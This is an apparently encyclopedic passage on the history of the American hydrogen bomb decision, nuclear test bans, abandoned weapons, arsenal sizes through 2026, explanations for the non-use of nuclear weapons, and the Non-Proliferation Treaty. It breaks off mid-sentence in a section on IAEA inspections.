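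DuBridge also doubted that the Super would be much more economical than atomic bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. Few targets were that large, and about thirty atomic bombs could destroy any realistic one. Each Super would use as much fissile material as four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have supplied four more. It would therefore do the work of thirty atomic bombs with resources that could have produced eight. Allowing for other costs, DuBridge thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed.

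The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, said a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable". In January 1950 they told the Secretary of Defense that they intended to destroy only the targets necessary in war, not large cities as such. They thought it foolish to argue that one weapon was more immoral than another, because war itself was immoral and the blame lay with whoever started it. They estimated that developing and testing a single bomb would cost $100 million to $200 million, which the country could easily afford.

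The Commission voted three to two against the Super. Lilienthal and his colleagues agreed that the Soviet Union could probably develop it about as quickly as the United States, and that Americans would be able to detect the first Soviet test. Commissioner Henry Smyth argued that a decision not to proceed would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The minority, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls on weapons of mass destruction and to build the Super only if this failed or seemed hopeless. Despite their votes, their plan resembled the Fermi–Rabi proposal in making the decision depend on the Soviet reply, though they did not expect a good one.

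### Truman's decision

Truman asked three officials to advise him on the Super. Lilienthal opposed it, and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, favoured it. The third was Dean Acheson, now Secretary of State, who had worked closely with Oppenheimer on international control in 1946. Oppenheimer talked to Acheson about the Super in the autumn of 1949 but did not persuade him. An associate remembered Acheson asking how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer gave up his plan to appeal directly to the President.

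The advisers had wanted Truman to make a public statement about the weapon and its effects. Their case depended on publicity, because American restraint could set an example only if people knew about it. But after a senator accidentally mentioned the Super on television in November, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss it in public, so journalists and outside scientists debated it without the people who knew most about it.

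On 31 January 1950 the three officials recommended developing the bomb at least as far as a test, although Lilienthal was reluctant. Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. He announced the same day that he had told the Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or super bomb". In a poll around that time, 73 per cent of Americans supported developing the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, although nearly half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

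The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying. Fuchs had attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946, and newspapers soon reported that he had given its secrets away. The news came too late to affect Truman's first decision but influenced his second. On 10 March he secretly ordered preparations to produce hydrogen bombs, before anyone knew whether one would work.

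Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists on either side determined the outcome. They consider Truman's decision to pursue the weapon virtually inevitable, given his own inclinations, his worry about public and congressional opinion, and his trust in Acheson. The advisers' timing also weakened their position. Their committee had endorsed slow work on the hydrogen bomb since 1947, and it turned against the weapon only when the Soviet atomic test led others to demand faster work. A Pentagon official complained that he could not understand the fuss about accelerating an existing programme.

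### Why the opponents joined the project

Many of the scientists had changed their minds before, and several did so again.

| Scientist | During the war | September 1945 | 1947 to mid-1949 | Late 1949 and early 1950 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if the Soviet Union also refrained | Worked on it |
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Accepted it |
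| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid it little attention | For | For |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For | Asked for a halt to tests in 1954 |
| Hans Bethe | No objection | – | No objection | Against | Worked on it |
| Teller | For | For | For | For | For |

Galison and Bernstein link these changes to events. After Hiroshima, Compton wrote that he and his colleagues would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with a hydrogen bomb. When the Baruch Plan failed, most of them came to accept that the American arsenal should grow. The Soviet atomic test then divided them, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, made open opposition difficult. Oppenheimer changed his mind especially quickly. On 21 October 1949 he wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and nine days later he signed the majority statement against it. He later credited much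 of this change to Conant, who had said the bomb would be built "over my dead body".

The last change followed a technical discovery. When Truman made his decision, Teller planned to fill a cylinder with liquid deuterium and heat part of it with an atomic bomb, hoping that fusion would spread through the rest. Within months, Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that igniting the fuel would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. By Hirsch and Mathews's figures, a reactor that makes one kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Fermi and Ulam then found that even ignited fuel would probably lose heat faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

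In early 1951 Teller and Ulam thought of compressing the fuel. In the version that succeeded, X-rays from an atomic bomb squeeze a separate capsule of deuterium to very high density. Dense fuel loses its heat more slowly, so fusion can sustain itself without large amounts of tritium. The Super suddenly looked practical and fairly cheap, and most of the remaining opposition among those who knew about it disappeared.

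At a 1954 government hearing on his loyalty, Oppenheimer said of this design that people pursue "technically sweet" work first and argue about it afterwards, and that the same had happened with the atomic bomb. In October 1949 he had tried to have the argument first. The committee rejected the Super even though it thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working, so its members had not relied on the bomb being impossible. Still, Bethe had hoped it would prove impossible, and refusing became harder once that hope was gone.

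Bethe's reason for joining was again the replaceability argument, more than the elegance of the design. He had always said he might work on the bomb if the Soviet Union seemed likely to get it first, and a workable American design made a Soviet one seem more likely too.

Individual refusals probably did little to slow the work. Los Alamos had trouble recruiting theorists, and Richard Feynman was among those who declined. But the breakthrough came from two men already working on the problem, and Bethe argued in 1952 that more staff would not have brought it sooner. Ulam, who said he had no moral doubts, thought it conceited to assume that a thing cannot be done "if you yourself won't work on it".

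Opposing the hydrogen bomb did Oppenheimer lasting harm. At the 1954 hearing, his critics accused him of delaying the bomb, and all eight witnesses against him had supported it in 1949. The Commission withdrew his access to secret information.

### Would it have been safe to wait?

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He began with the order of the tests. The table draws on his account and on details of the Soviet bombs from *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017). A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT.

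| Date | Country | Test | Energy (megatons) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 | First two-stage hydrogen bomb design; weighed about 80 tons |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 0.5 | Fission only |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | 0.4 | Single stage, with layers of uranium and fusion fuel |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 | Two-stage design that an aircraft could carry |
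| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 | First Soviet two-stage bomb |

York imagined two alternative histories. In both, the United States gives up the Super in 1950 but keeps improving fission bombs and boosters, and the Soviet Union does not follow its example. The Soviet Union tests Joe 4 in August 1953, as it did in reality. The United States already has King, which is slightly more powerful, but responds to the partly thermonuclear Soviet test with a crash programme. Helped by better computers and data from booster tests, it tests a bomb like Mike between September 1955 and April 1956.

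York thought that without the success of the American Mike test to spur it on, the Soviet Union would most probably not have tested a two-stage bomb until 1957 or 1958, and the United States would still have been ahead. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet test would have come in 1955, as it really did, and the two countries would have succeeded within months of each other. York thought this gap would not matter, because building a significant number of weapons takes years after a first test. Until then, the large American stock of fission bombs would have kept the country safe.

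This estimate depends on American scientists finding the two-stage design on schedule. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the design had come from a series of accidents and that nobody could have predicted when it would be found. One of these accidents was the choice of design for George, a 1951 experiment in which radiation from an atomic bomb heated and compressed a little deuterium and tritium. The United States had added George to its programme in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. If the government had given up the Super, it might not have carried out the experiment, and Teller might not have thought of the two-stage design. Teller, however, considered the design a natural development of earlier work. If he was right, York's schedule is more believable.

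York may also have underestimated Joe 4, the Soviet layered bomb. He thought it could have become a practical weapon if there had been any reason to make it one. Wellerstein and Geist show from later Russian sources that it was already small enough for an aircraft to carry and that its designers hoped to make it much more powerful. By August 1955 they had a version with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons ready to test, and they abandoned it only because the two-stage bomb was better. Without American hydrogen bombs, the Soviet Union might have had the most powerful weapon in the world for a time. But this version needed about four times as much nuclear explosive material as the two-stage bomb, so it would have been hard to build in large numbers. York's conclusion that waiting would have been safe still seems reasonable, but with a smaller margin of safety than he thought.

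Oppenheimer and Andrei Sakharov disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would have followed an American example. Oppenheimer told Alvarez in October 1949 that if the United States did not build the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union would not either. Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, already understood what the weapon could do and would not have given it up. He believed they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

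Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and had no part in Stalin's decisions, but the history of the programme supports him. The Soviet Union had begun studying a hydrogen bomb after receiving intelligence about American work in 1945. According to *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, a Scientific American post by the historian Gennady Gorelik, a report from Fuchs convinced Soviet leaders in the spring of 1948 that the Americans were making an intensive effort. They set up a second team, which included Sakharov. The Americans were in fact doing very little. By Teller's count, three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for a total of about eleven months. But the low level of American effort was secret, so it could not reassure anyone.

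York's claim did not depend on Stalin's goodwill. He hoped that delay might have postponed very large bombs until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in limiting arms. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought the possible benefit justified a small risk. Sakharov's argument implies that an early agreement was very unlikely. It is weaker evidence of what Stalin's successors might have done after his death in March 1953, a year before Soviet designers worked out the two-stage bomb.

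### Did the first American test give away the secret?

In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush tried to stop the Mike test. It proposed an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban all hydrogen bomb tests, an idea similar to the Fermi–Rabi pledge and to some later test bans. Bush said that such an agreement would have been "self-policing", because everyone would have known at once if a country broke it. The panel found no support in Washington. Truman wanted to postpone Mike until after the presidential election, but the Commission's advisers thought even a brief delay too wasteful. The test took place on 1 November, three days before the vote.

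Bush and Oppenheimer also worried about what Soviet scientists could learn from the fallout. Hirsch and Mathews explain how the debris could have revealed the design. Fusion in highly compressed fuel produces an extremely dense burst of neutrons. Uranium in the bomb absorbs many of them in quick succession and turns into unusual heavy isotopes, which drift round the world. A laboratory that measured the proportions of these isotopes could infer that the fuel had been highly compressed. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the Mike debris.

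Bethe thought the Soviet Union had probably learned the secret by analysing debris from the Mike test, and that the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955 were about the time it would have needed. He admitted he could not prove this, but British scientists had told him in 1960 that they discovered the importance of compression by analysing fallout the Americans had given them from the 1955 Soviet test.

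Evidence from Russian archives has since weakened the argument. The historian David Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) describes the findings of German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist who used papers closed to foreign scholars. Goncharov found evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. They kept trying to make their own version of Teller's cylinder work until early 1954, which would be strange if they had already learned of a better approach from the debris.

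How Soviet scientists found that approach remains uncertain. Goncharov suggested that the power of the Bravo test led them to re-examine Fuchs's 1948 report, which had mentioned compression by radiation. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, suspected another spy. Gorelik thinks Sakharov reached the idea independently, and that a colleague then recognised it from Fuchs's report. None of these explanations requires the scientists to have worked out the approach by analysing fallout.

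Holloway concludes from Goncharov's work that Truman's announcement and the Mike and Bravo tests all made Soviet leaders treat their own hydrogen bomb as more urgent.

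## What have nuclear powers refrained from since 1945?

The Bravo test of 1954 alarmed the public as well as the Soviet government. Radioactive dust, or fallout, settled on inhabited islands in the Pacific and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat whose radio operator died six months later. That April, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Limits on testing come closer to limits on research than any others that nuclear powers have since accepted, because designers rely on explosions to find out whether a new idea works.

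### Stopping the tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, when they opened talks on a test ban. They signed no agreement, and their laboratories kept working. In 1960 and 1961, scientists at Los Alamos carried out 35 "hydronuclear" experiments to make sure that an accident could not set off a warhead. In these experiments, a chain reaction began but released no more energy than a few pounds of TNT.

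In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that he would resume testing. Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues for meddling in politics. Soviet tests began on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the most powerful in history. The nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

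| Period | Nuclear tests (approximate) | Limits on testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 300 | None until the moratorium of late 1958 |
| 1959–1960 | 3, all French | Informal moratorium |
| 1961–1962 | 250 | Moratorium collapses in September 1961 |
| 1963–September 1996 | 1,500 | Partial ban from October 1963 |
| Since September 1996 | 10 | Comprehensive ban, not in force |

The partial test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered three. To win over his generals and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests.

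Because of that promise, the partial ban did little to slow weapons research. About three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place underground, and American laboratories used underground tests to develop every type of warhead now in the US arsenal. The ban's main benefit was to public health. In the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a group of campaigning organisations attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to fallout. Such figures are uncertain because doctors can rarely trace an individual cancer to a test. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

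Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after 18 months. Gorbachev stopped testing again in October 1991. This time France suspended its tests in April 1992, and the American Congress forced a moratorium on a reluctant President Bush that autumn. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had also hoped to set an example, but Gorbachev's succeeded only after the rivalry behind the tests had largely ended.

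The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatories, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified it. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

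The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that the United States could maintain its warheads indefinitely without testing them. Even so, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all declared moratoria on testing. The only countries definitely known to have tested since 1996 are India and Pakistan, which both tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

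### Weapons research without explosions

In the 1990s the United States replaced nuclear testing with a research programme called stockpile stewardship, which the National Nuclear Security Administration runs. Technicians take apart a sample of ageing warheads each year to look for faults. In subcritical experiments, scientists use ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium as a bomb would, but in a way that prevents a self-sustaining chain reaction. They photograph the metal with X-rays and measure how it behaves. Other teams use giant lasers to compress tiny capsules of fusion fuel. Scientists then combine these results with data from old tests to simulate a complete explosion on supercomputers.

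Weapons science has continued since testing ended, through a programme that costs about $25 billion a year and employs tens of thousands of people. Rusten (2026), a former American arms control official, writes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that American secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that they see no technical or military need to test. Rusten adds that Russia relies on similarly strong methods. In 2025 the United States finished its first B61-13, a bomb for hard or large targets, without a nuclear test.

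The moratorium has constrained new designs more than maintenance. The Hoover Institution summarises a 2012 study by the American National Research Council of what countries could learn from tests of different sizes. Hydronuclear tests might help Russia maintain or modernise its weapons but would add little to American methods. Tests equivalent to between one and 100 tons of TNT would let the United States, Russia or China partly check their computer models and develop low-yield weapons. A country would probably need several tests of many thousands of tons to deploy a strategic weapon outside its past experience.

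The ban on nuclear testing protects the lead of the countries that tested most. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests, Russia and the Soviet Union 715, and China 45. China therefore has less data to check its simulations against and would arguably gain the most if everyone resumed testing. But it has expanded its arsenal quickly without openly resuming tests, so the ban limits the variety of weapons more than their number.

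### The moratorium in 2025 and 2026

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days earlier, Russia had announced tests of a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, but not of any nuclear explosive. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said the planned American tests were "not nuclear explosions". President Putin told officials to consider whether Russia should prepare for nuclear tests. That autumn, the United States cast the only vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

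The dispute is partly about what counts as a test. The treaty bans any "nuclear weapon test explosion" without defining the term. The United States, Britain and France interpret the ban as "zero yield", which rules out even a brief self-sustaining chain reaction. Russia and China say they are observing moratoria but have not specified what these cover. Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of conducting hydronuclear tests. Suspicions about China go back further. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) cites an earlier congressional committee's warning that small tests might be continuing there.

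In February 2026 the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which muffles an explosion's shock waves, for example by setting it off in a large cavity. A second official, Christopher Yeaw, later put the explosion at ten tons of TNT or more. China called the charge an outright lie. The organisation that monitors the test ban had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. It could not determine their cause because its network can identify only explosions of about 500 tons or more. The test ban treaty allows inspectors to visit the site, but only once it is in force.

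The same month, Yeaw said the United States was ready to carry out its own low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests* (2026). Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026) reported that in August he argued the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing for explosive testing while seeking arms control. Russia's foreign ministry called American statements about test preparations a threat to the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). In mid-November, Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) reported Moscow's position that it would keep its moratorium but respond if the United States tested.

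The United States had not resumed explosive tests by then. NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests elsewhere. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported in October that Washington was seeking to exchange nuclear site visits with Beijing. Visitors with radiation detectors could check whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which distant seismographs cannot do. In 2023, an American official had offered to let other countries observe subcritical experiments in this way.

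### Weapons left unbuilt

Governments have also abandoned many nuclear weapons before building or deploying them, though often for reasons that do not count as research restraint. In his survey for Verfassungsblog, Maas attributes only a few cases of technological restraint to real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure.

Very large bombs had little use. Edward Teller proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb, which Maas puts at 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy, as DuBridge had pointed out in 1949, and as missiles became more accurate, smaller warheads were enough for most targets. The Soviet 50-megaton bomb weighed about 27 tonnes and barely fitted under a specially modified aircraft. The partial test ban was another obstacle, because nobody could safely test such a large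 bomb underground.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material to poison an area without a nuclear explosion. The United States tested some in Utah around 1950, and the Soviet Union and Britain also studied them. All three countries gave up the idea. The material was dangerous to handle, decayed in storage and killed too slowly to stop an army, and atomic bombs were becoming plentiful. In 1979, long after losing interest in these weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty to ban them, but it was never concluded.

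The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to develop a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. A crash could have scattered radioactive material from the reactor, and shielding the crew made the aircraft very heavy. In 1964 the government dropped Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered missile whose engine had worked in ground tests. Ballistic missiles could do the same job, and Pluto would have given off radiation over any allied country it crossed.

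Russia has since revived the idea of a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In October 2025 it tested one, the Burevestnik, and claimed it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, note that the test followed several catastrophic failures and that the missile is probably years from deployment. Russia wants it partly to get past American missile defences. These did not exist in 1964, and a decision that a weapon is useless holds only while the circumstances behind it last.

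Treaties played a larger part in limiting missile defence. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two defended sites each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one. Each expected that if it built a nationwide defence, the other would add enough missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based in space, in the air or at sea. Laboratory research remained legal, partly because satellites could not have detected it.

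President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 made this distinction harder to maintain. It included Project Excalibur, a proposed X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion in space, and later Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small interceptors in orbit. The United States built neither. Maas cites treaty commitments and concern about risk as reasons for giving up such systems, but Excalibur's tests were also disappointing, and the collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main purpose of Brilliant Pebbles. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2025 Trump announced the Golden Dome, a missile defence for the whole country. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

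These cases fit a general rule that the political scientist Heather Williams (2026) describes in *Disarmament by Replacement*: states have often given up weapons they no longer needed and "almost never disarmed weapons they still valued". Missile defence is a partial exception. Both superpowers wanted protection from attack, but they accepted limits on missile defence for 30 years because they expected unlimited competition to leave them no safer.

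### Fewer warheads, newer weapons

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. By January 2026 it had an estimated 12,187. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 President Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. These cuts involved no treaty or inspections. Both governments had come to see many of these weapons as a liability, particularly as the Soviet Union was breaking up.

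Formal treaties limited long-range weapons. The last, New START, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each under its counting rules. It expired in February 2026. According to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts that the existing US arsenal was large enough to deal with China's as well as Russia's. Trump called for a new agreement that would include China. The treaty had also provided official figures on deployed forces, and without them outsiders rely more on estimates.

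The figures below come from SIPRI (2026). Usable warheads exclude those that have been retired and are waiting for dismantlement.

| Country | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Total including retired, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | 225 |
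| India | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year, although part of the increase came from a new assessment of Russian forces. SIPRI expects the total to start rising as dismantlement slows and deployment speeds up. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal, and both France and Britain now keep the size of their arsenals secret.

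Countries kept developing better warheads even as they cut the number they held. New START limited the number of weapons but not research on them. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons, and Kristensen and Korda find that the work goes well beyond maintenance. Cost overruns and engineering problems have slowed it more than treaties have. The American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget, while Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests.

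### Why has nobody used the bomb since Nagasaki?

Deterrence, the threat of devastating retaliation, is the simplest explanation for the absence of nuclear attacks since August 1945. It fits the Cold War, when neither superpower could attack the other without risking its own destruction. When India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, Indian aircraft struck bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Deterrence also gives governments a reason to continue weapons research, because they want their enemies to believe the weapons will work.

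Deterrence explains less about wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States did not use the bomb in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use it in Afghanistan, even though each was losing. Britain did not use it against Argentina in 1982. Fear of a rival superpower may have contributed, but it cannot explain why the United States consistently held back during its nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949.

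In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that people came to regard nuclear weapons as wrong in themselves, whatever the military gain. She compares American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. They had no wish to honour it, so their frustration is good evidence that they felt constrained by it. By 1991, in Tannenwald's account, American leaders hardly considered nuclear use a real option.

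Nuclear weapons also had little military use in several of these wars, so a taboo may not be needed to explain why leaders held back. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1966 that the weapons would not be decisive in Vietnam, where the enemy was dispersed and offered few good targets. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study a nuclear attack on Iraqi forces. They found that it would take a considerable number of weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division in the desert.

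T. V. Paul, another political scientist, calls non-use a tradition rather than a taboo in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), because a taboo makes an action unthinkable, whereas nuclear powers plan for nuclear war and sometimes threaten it. He argues that the tradition began with practical calculations and grew stronger with each year of non-use. In his account, leaders uphold it because they expect that breaking it would ruin their country's reputation and encourage others to use the bomb, so they could decide to break it if the stakes were high enough. This seems to fit the official record better than Tannenwald's account, although she is right that moral revulsion is part of what makes the damage to a country's reputation so severe.

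Luck also played a part. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine under pressure from American warships reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped dissuade him. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study from the British institute Chatham House, describes 13 occasions when governments or officers came close to using nuclear weapons.

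The long record of non-use cannot rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be about 44 per cent (0.99 to the power of 81). At a yearly risk of 3 per cent, it would be about 8 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against very high estimates, but it is compatible with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which would make an attack about as likely as not over the next 70 years.

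### Testing the taboo with surveys

If most people held a true taboo against using nuclear weapons, they would reject them even when the alternatives worked less well. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). A representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The president could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. Both options would kill the same number of civilians, and the researchers varied only the chance of success.

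When both attacks had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional attack had only a 45 per cent chance, just over half preferred the nuclear one. Those who still opposed it mostly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies, a reason closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo. The scenario made nuclear use unusually easy to accept, since the target was a terrorist group's bomb and the nuclear attack killed no more civilians than the conventional one.

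Sagan and Valentino removed this advantage in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their new scenario, the United States was fighting Iran and could either march on Tehran, losing an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. When it would kill two million, 48 per cent preferred it, and nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it.

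Later studies found that people's answers depend partly on what they are asked to think about. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), which Janina Dill wrote with Sagan and Valentino, extended the research to Britain, France and Israel and again found that many people would accept nuclear use when it promised a military advantage. But *Still Taboo?* (2021), by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, found that support fell when respondents read vivid descriptions of what nuclear weapons do to people. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran survey for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found more resistance when they prompted people to consider the ethics and law of killing civilians.

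The people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons may be more cautious than the public. Reid Pauly studied records of war games played by American officials and experts for *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, sometimes even when their side was doing badly. Their reasons included fear of escalation and concern for their country's reputation. However, a game cannot reproduce the pressure of a real war. If a president did decide to use the bomb, the surveys suggest that public opposition might not stop him.

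## Has the non-proliferation regime stopped the spread of nuclear weapons?

Most countries have no nuclear weapons. The main agreement against their spread is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which every country except India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan has joined at some point. The treaty, inspections, export controls, sanctions and alliances together form the non-proliferation regime. Since the treaty opened for signature in 1968, only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first nuclear device, and South Africa later gave up its weapons. It is much harder to establish how many other countries would have built one without the regime.

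### What the parties promised

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. India considers this discriminatory and has never signed the treaty.

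Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help other countries to make them. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to receive or manufacture them. Neither article mentions research, and the treaty does not define "manufacture". William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, told senators in 1968 that much would depend on purpose. He said that making a part useful only in a bomb would break the treaty, while enriching uranium under inspection for a peaceful programme would not. A country can therefore learn much of what it would need to know to make a bomb without breaking its promise.

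Article III requires the non-nuclear parties to accept inspection. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits countries with the technology to share it. Article V also promised the non-nuclear parties the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as digging canals, but no country has used this provision.

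Article VI has caused more resentment than any other part of the bargain. All parties, including the five with nuclear weapons, undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline for finishing. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised, in a non-binding opinion, that the duty includes concluding such negotiations. More than 70 countries, none of them nuclear-armed, have since joined a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright.

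A party can leave the treaty under Article X if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are. The treaty was originally to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They hold a conference about every five years to review how well it is working.

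### How inspectors check

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each non-nuclear party declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its plants. Operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. For any period,

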